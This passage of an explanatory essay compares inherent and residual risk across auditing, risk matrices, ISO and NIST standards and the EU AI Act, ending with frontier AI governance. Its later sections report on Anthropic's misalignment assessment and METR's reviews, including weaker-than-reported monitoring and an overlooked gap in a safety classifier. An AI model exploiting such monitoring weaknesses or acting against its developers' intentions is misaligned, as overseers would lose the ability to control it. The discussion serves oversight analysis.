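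The drawback is that ten controls can fail in 1,023 combinations, so an assessor has to choose the plausible ones, particularly failures with a common cause. If one engineer looks after both the filters and the backups, both could lapse when that engineer leaves. *Never compare inherent to residual risk again*, an opinion piece from the training company RISK-ACADEMY, recommends drawing these failure paths as decision trees or as bow-tie diagrams, which show an event's causes on one side and its consequences on the other.

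The failure table is worth the extra work for a few important risks, but the single inherent figure is probably good enough for a first pass through 200 risks.

### Can auditors judge inherent risk separately?

The best evidence on whether people can estimate inherent risk comes from auditing. It applies only loosely to COSO's broader version.

Even so, auditors seem to find it hard to ignore controls. In *Do auditors assess inherent risk as if there are no controls?*, Miller, Cipriano and Ramsay (2012) surveyed and interviewed a small sample of practising auditors, who appeared to assume some working controls when they rated inherent risk. In *Inherent risk and indicative factors*, Shailer, Wade and colleagues (1998) had already found that a third of the senior auditors they studied in Sydney, Kuala Lumpur and Auckland assessed the two risks jointly.

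This can lead an auditor to count the same controls twice. In the audit with an inherent risk of 80% and a control risk of 50%, detection risk could be at most 12.5%. If the auditor assumes some controls when rating inherent risk and puts it at 60%, the maximum rises to 5% ÷ (60% × 50%) = 16.7%, and the auditor does too little testing.

Auditors who assess inherent risk and control risk separately should still consider each when judging the other. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000), Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler imagine two firms with identical controls, one of which is inherently riskier. The controls are more likely to let a misstatement through at the riskier firm. For example, if a check catches each material error 80% of the time, a firm with one error has a 20% chance of missing it. A firm with ten errors has an 89% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰).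 Control risk should therefore be higher where inherent risk is higher, which the audit formula allows.

Studies disagree about whether auditors' ratings follow this pattern:

- **Waller (1993)** analysed about 5,000 assessments from 215 audits by KPMG Peat Marwick and found no significant association between the two ratings. In most cases the auditors had set control risk at its maximum, probably to save effort, which left little variation in which an association could appear.
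- **Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2***, gave eight cases to 124 senior auditors and managers, varying four inherent risk factors and the results of control tests. The two ratings were positively correlated.
- **Blay, Kizirian and Sneathen (2008), in *Evidential Effort And Risk Assessment In Auditing***, examined the revenue part of 78 audits from one office of a large firm and found a correlation of 0.75. They cite Waller as having found a correlation too, which is a mistake.

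Messier and Austen take their result as a sign that auditors understand the dependence. That would explain why inherent risk factors changed the ratings of control risk. But control risk factors also changed the ratings of inherent risk, which the definition doesn't explain. This second effect looks more like the problem that Miller and colleagues describe.

Keeping the two ratings separate seems to preserve some information. Blay and colleagues found that the separate ratings explained the type and amount of evidence auditors gathered better than the two multiplied together. This finding is tentative because the coefficients in the paper's text do not match those in its tables.

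Waller also came closest to testing whether inherent risk ratings are accurate, by comparing them with the misstatements auditors later found. Across all the claims in the accounts, higher ratings were only weakly associated with more misstatements. The association was considerably stronger for the most important claim about each account. For the less important claims, auditors tended to repeat the same rating mechanically. People can apparently judge inherent risk fairly well when they think carefully about it, which is an argument for estimating it for a few major risks rather than every line in a register.

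According to the IAASB staff guide *ISA 315 (Revised 2019) Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement* (2022), auditors must assess inherent risk and control risk separately for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2021. The IAASB, which sets international auditing standards, began the revision after a review found that auditors were inconsistent about which risks they treated as significant. Auditors now place inherent risk on a spectrum according to the likelihood and size of a possible misstatement, and an unlikely but very large one can rank high.

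If auditors do not plan to test a company's controls, they must set control risk at its maximum, so that the assessed risk equals the inherent risk. Enterprise risk managers could usefully adopt the same rule. If nobody at the payments company had ever tried to restore the backups, a cautious risk manager would assume a loss of $5m per attack instead of $2m and record the current risk as $0.5m.

### Problems with scoring in general

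Many organisations score likelihood and consequence on short scales instead of estimating them in percentages and dollars. They then multiply the scores or look up the result in a coloured grid called a risk matrix. The criticisms of this method are serious, but they apply to current and residual risk as much as to inherent risk.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of these grids and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose the payments company uses these scales:

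| Score | Likelihood per year | Loss per event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 10% | Up to $1m |
| 2 | Over 10%, up to 50% | Over $1m, up to $5m |
| 3 | Over 50% | Over $5m |

A 9% chance of losing $4.9m has an expected loss of $0.44m a year and scores 2 on a risk matrix (likelihood 1 × impact 2). An 11% chance of losing $1.1m has an expected loss of $0.12m a year but scores 4 (2 × 2). Cox found that a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when more likely events tend to be less harmful.

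On these scales, ransomware scores 4 without controls and 2 with them, so a tenfold reduction appears as a halving. Scoring therefore makes comparisons between inherent and current risk even less reliable. The scoring problem is separate from the problem of defining "no controls", so dropping only inherent risk or only the matrix would leave one of them unsolved.

More scientists, engineers and managers have since sided with Cox, according to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021). *How People Understand Risk Matrices* reports two randomised online experiments, with 2,699 participants in total, on how well people read the matrices. The matrices were not always better than plain text.

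Multiplying likelihood by consequence also hides extreme losses, even when the consequence is measured in dollars. RISK-ACADEMY accepts expected loss for budgeting but prefers measures such as conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst years. A 5% annual chance of losing $2m and a 0.1% annual chance of losing $100m both have an expected annual loss of $100,000, but in the worst 1% of years the average loss is $2m for the first and $10m for the second.

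COSO's 2026 practice paper criticizes "scoring theater" and recommends showing leaders a range of outcomes and the triggers that would make them change course. For ransomware, that might mean telling the board that an attack would cost $2m, or $5m if the backups failed, and that a failed restoration test would prompt an immediate review.

The paper draws on a January 2026 survey of risk leaders and practitioners by COSO and the accounting firm Crowe. Only 7% of risk management programmes were fully integrated into strategy decisions, and 54% were most often seen as a compliance or assurance function. About 98% of respondents wanted risk management to play a more strategic role, as would be expected of people who work in it. These results concern the influence of whole programmes, so they are not evidence for or against inherent risk.

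Only 20% of respondents reported high psychological safety in leadership discussions, and this result matters more for the quality of the estimates. If engineers are afraid to admit that the backups often fail, the company will underestimate its current risk whichever baseline it uses.

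## How did the two terms enter AI governance?

"Residual risk" entered AI governance mainly through ISO and European Union law. ISO used the term in its general vocabulary and later in its standards for information security and AI, and the US government adopted it from ISO in a framework. The EU took most of its wording from its own law on medical devices. "Inherent risk" is much rarer in AI governance, although AI companies do something similar when they assess what a model could do and then what their safeguards would prevent.

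### From information security to AI management

The fourth edition of ISO/IEC 27005 (ISO, 2022) gives guidance on information security risks and supports ISO/IEC 27001, the standard against which organisations certify their information security. ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to have its risk owners approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risks, and ISO/IEC 27005 has a clause on each step. A risk owner is whoever is accountable for a risk and has the authority to manage it. At the payments company, the head of payments might own the ransomware risk and accept the residual $0.08m a year once the nightly backups are running.

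Earlier editions of ISO/IEC 27005 treated risk acceptance as a separate stage. *ISO/IEC 27005:2022 main changes and implications*, an article from the training and certification company PECB, explains that ISO removed that stage in 2022 and added a clause on accepting residual risk.

ISO/IEC 27005 uses Guide 73's definition of residual risk, but ISO changed the note that had made "retained risk" a synonym. Under the new note, residual risks "can also contain retained risk", so they may include risks that nobody has decided to retain. The standard's list of risk terms has no entry for inherent risk.

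ISO (2023) extended its general guidelines to AI in ISO/IEC 23894, which follows the clause structure of ISO 31000:2018 and adds advice where AI seems to need it. Its definitions, including the one for residual risk, come from ISO 31000:2018 and Guide 73:2009. It cites both by year, so only those editions apply. A third edition of ISO 31000 would not change the meaning of terms in ISO/IEC 23894 until ISO revised that standard too. The European version, ISO (2024), has identical text.

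Some of the added advice suggests that residual risk is harder to estimate for AI. ISO notes that some AI systems keep learning after release, that historical information can be limited, and that contracts or intellectual property may prevent a developer from tracking how customers use a system. An estimate of residual risk could therefore go out of date even if the developer changes no controls.

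ISO/IEC 42001:2023 sets requirements for managing AI, and organisations can certify against it. It borrows the approval step from ISO/IEC 27001 almost word for word, except that "designated management", rather than the risk owners, approves the plan and accepts the residual AI risks.

### Two definitions in the NIST framework

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines residual risk as the risk remaining after treatment and cites Guide 73. NIST also adapted its definition of risk tolerance from Guide 73, but does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate.

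The framework defines residual risk differently in its list of recommended actions. In MANAGE 1.4, it recommends that organisations document the negative residual risks facing end users and anyone who acquires the system, and it defines these risks as "the sum of all unmitigated risks".

Suppose the payments company starts offering small loans and builds an AI system to decide who can repay. The system wrongly refuses 2,000 creditworthy people a year. Each pays $300 more for a loan elsewhere, for a total loss of $600,000. The company has staff review borderline refusals, which halves the loss to $300,000. The system also approves some loans that people can't afford, which costs those borrowers $100,000 a year, and the company chooses not to reduce that risk.

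Under Guide 73, the residual risk to customers is $400,000 a year. On a literal reading of MANAGE 1.4, it is only $100,000, because the company has mitigated the risk of wrongful refusals and the definition counts only unmitigated risks. NIST probably meant to count the unmitigated part of every risk, which would make the total $400,000 again. The word "sum" is also a problem, because nobody can add a privacy breach to a wrongful refusal without first putting both on the same scale.

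Both wordings have spread to other tools. *ResidualRisk*, an entry in an online data model of the framework, uses the Guide 73 definition. myctrl.tools' *AI & Autonomous Technologies Negative Residual Risks*, an entry in a catalogue of controls, uses the "sum" definition. Two companies could therefore report different residual risks from the same facts and both believe they were following NIST.

NIST is updating the framework. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those changes don't concern residual risk, but the revision would be a good opportunity to choose one definition.

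### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risk throughout a system's life. A provider is, roughly, anyone who develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. High-risk systems include those that assess whether people are creditworthy, so the payments company's lending system would qualify if the company used it in the EU.

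The provider's measures must leave an acceptable residual risk for each hazard and an acceptable overall residual risk for the system. The payments company would have to judge wrongful refusals and unaffordable loans separately and then together. This prevents a company from dividing a large risk into many small ones that each look tolerable.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 applies this test to medical devices in almost the same words. Both laws then list the same kinds of measure: safer design, protective measures against risks that design cannot eliminate, and information and training for users. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, has the same sequence and also has separate evaluations for individual and overall residual risk.

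The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act was even closer to the medical regulation because it also required providers to tell users about the residual risks. Legislators removed this requirement from Article 9, although the Act has other rules on what information providers must supply.

The definitions also come from product safety. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, as do ISO 14971 and ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises people who write safety standards. Article 9 refers to "each hazard". The Act does not define "hazard", but product-safety standards define it as a potential source of harm.

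| | AI Act, Article 9 | Medical Device Regulation | ISO 31000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of risk | Probability and severity of harm | Probability and severity of harm | Effect of uncertainty on objectives |
| Main interests at stake | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Health and safety of patients, users and others | The organisation's objectives |
| What must be acceptable | Residual risk from each hazard and overall | Residual risk from each hazard and overall | Whatever the organisation's criteria cover |
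| Taking more risk to pursue an opportunity | Not a listed measure | Not a listed measure | A treatment option |

Article 9 and ISO 31000 both describe a repeated process of identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risk. But ISO 14971 has much the same process, so this resemblance is weak evidence that legislators borrowed from ISO 31000. The two-part test and the definition of risk are much stronger evidence that they drew on product safety.

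Only part of the medical device approach carried over to Article 9. A device maker can weigh a risk against the benefit to patients, but Article 9 does not mention benefits and sets no acceptable level of risk. It also covers fundamental rights, which are harder to measure than injuries. A manufacturer can count burns from a faulty heating pad, but many people wrongly refused a loan by a lending system will never learn of the mistake.

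A company that follows ISO/IEC 23894 should therefore not assume that it complies with Article 9. ISO warns that standards define risk differently, which often causes confusion. European standards bodies have been working on a separate standard for AI risk management, prEN 18228, to support the Act.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 9 was to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The dates may have changed since then, and the consolidated text of the Act contains the current ones.

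### Capabilities first, then safeguards

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. These rules began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply.

The Code's chapter on safety and security covers the most advanced models. Companies that sign it define tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and set criteria in advance for accepting a risk. They then consider their safeguards, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. Setting the criteria first resembles ISO 31000, while assessing capabilities before safeguards resembles COSO's distinction between inherent and residual risk. Neither resemblance shows that the drafters borrowed from those frameworks.

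OpenAI came closer to COSO's pair in the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework, which scored a model's risk before and after mitigation. These scores were equivalent to inherent and residual risk, though the framework did not use those terms. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its score after mitigation was "medium" or lower.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) follows a similar order in its section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic argues first that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then that the expected harm from various kinds of misalignment is low, and finally that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. The headings for these claims use neither "inherent risk" nor "residual risk".

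The phrase "absolute risk" in discussions of Anthropic's policy could also mislead readers who know ISO's history. ISO's 2007 draft used it for the level of risk without existing controls. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy behind these reports, uses it for the whole risk, as opposed to the amount that one company adds. The commentary describes an aim of being candid when a model poses "absolute risk" but adds little "marginal risk" because other companies' models are already dangerous.

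Inherent risk is also hard to define for an AI model because training could count either as a control or as part of the model. Anthropic trains its models to behave well, and under COSO's 2017 wording that training is probably a "focused action" against misalignment. The inherent risk would then be the risk from a model without the training, which is not the model Anthropic deploys. If the training instead counts as part of the model, inherent risk is much lower. The same problem arises in deciding whether a building's doors count as security controls.

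In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, avoided much of this difficulty by considering the reasons for low risk separately. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. Safeguards and alignment training contributed less to their conclusion.

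A hypothetical comparison shows why the reason matters. Suppose that two companies' models each carry a 0.1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe:

| | Chance without safeguards | Share that safeguards prevent | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 0.2% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Company B | 10% | 99% | 0.1% |
| Company A's next model, same safeguards | 10% | 50% | 5% |

The first two rows have the same residual risk, but company A is in a much worse position to release a more capable model. Even the 5% in the last row may be too low, because safeguards that stop half of a weak model's attempts might stop a smaller share of a strong model's. As with flooding and ransomware at the payments company, a list of current risks alone would not show the difference.

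Jurkovic and colleagues did not think Anthropic's report was adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

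There are other reasons to be cautious about the safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The post also describes how Anthropic had overlooked an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. After disclosing the gap, Anthropic assessed the risks from known chemical and biological weapons less favourably. Residual risk during those months was presumably higher than the company believed.

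A second METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined the risk that AI could dangerously speed up AI research. METR had much greater access to non-public data for this review. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A capability threshold can therefore require more caution even when the estimated risk of catastrophe is low.

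### Who may accept a risk to other people?

When the head of payments accepts a ransomware risk of $0.08m a year, the company bears most of the loss. With the lending system, most of the loss falls on applicants who have not agreed to the risk and may not know about it.

Suppose that each wrongful refusal costs the company $20 in lost profit. Before the staff review, the company loses $40,000 a year and applicants lose $600,000. The review costs $150,000 a year and halves both losses, so this is how it looks from each point of view:

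| Losses counted | Saved by the review | Cost of the review | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's only | $20,000 | $150,000 | −$130,000 |
| The company's and applicants' | $320,000 | $150,000 | +$170,000 |

A manager who counts only the company's losses would accept the original risk and cancel the review. This is the main difficulty in applying ISO 31000 and COSO to AI governance. Both measure risk by its effect on an organisation's own objectives, while laws such as the AI Act exist largely to protect people outside it.

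Defenders of ISO can reply that nothing in its process limits an organisation to considering its own losses. The risk criteria can reflect legal duties, and the context for setting them includes outsiders' needs and expectations. ISO recommends talking to outside groups about the harms and benefits of AI, and mentions risks to individuals and societies. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of an AI system's impact on individuals, groups and societies. NIST, which has mapped its framework onto the final draft of that standard, lists this impact assessment as a separate clause from risk assessment and treatment.

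This reply is correct, but how much it helps depends on the organisation's criteria. If the payments company treats the law only as a source of possible fines, it might add a 5% annual chance of a $1m fine, or $50,000 a year. Its own expected loss without the review would then be $90,000 a year. If it used the same $0.1m limit as for ransomware, the risk would still be acceptable, even though applicants were losing $600,000. A criterion that the system may wrongly refuse no more than 1,000 creditworthy people a year would protect applicants much better, because the company would then need the review.

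Consulting outsiders also does not give them a veto. ISO says consultation affects a decision "through influence rather than power". Applicants could tell the company that 2,000 wrongful refusals were too many, and the manager in charge could still accept the risk.

In product safety, by contrast, ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines tolerable risk by the current values of society, so a manufacturer's willingness to take a risk isn't enough to make it tolerable. The AI Act moves in this direction by making acceptable residual risk a legal requirement. But the provider still judges first whether the risk is acceptable, and for credit scoring it generally checks its own compliance without an outside assessor. Public authorities can intervene later, even against a system that complies with the Act, if they find that it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

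The problem is most serious for frontier models because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no say in the decision. Anthropic sets its own thresholds, and its August report lists changes to two of them, for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Publishing the changes at least lets outsiders question them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

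External review is a partial remedy, but only if reviewers can publish what they find. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or redact any part of it, although Jurkovic and colleagues report that it made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change. For the November review, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.
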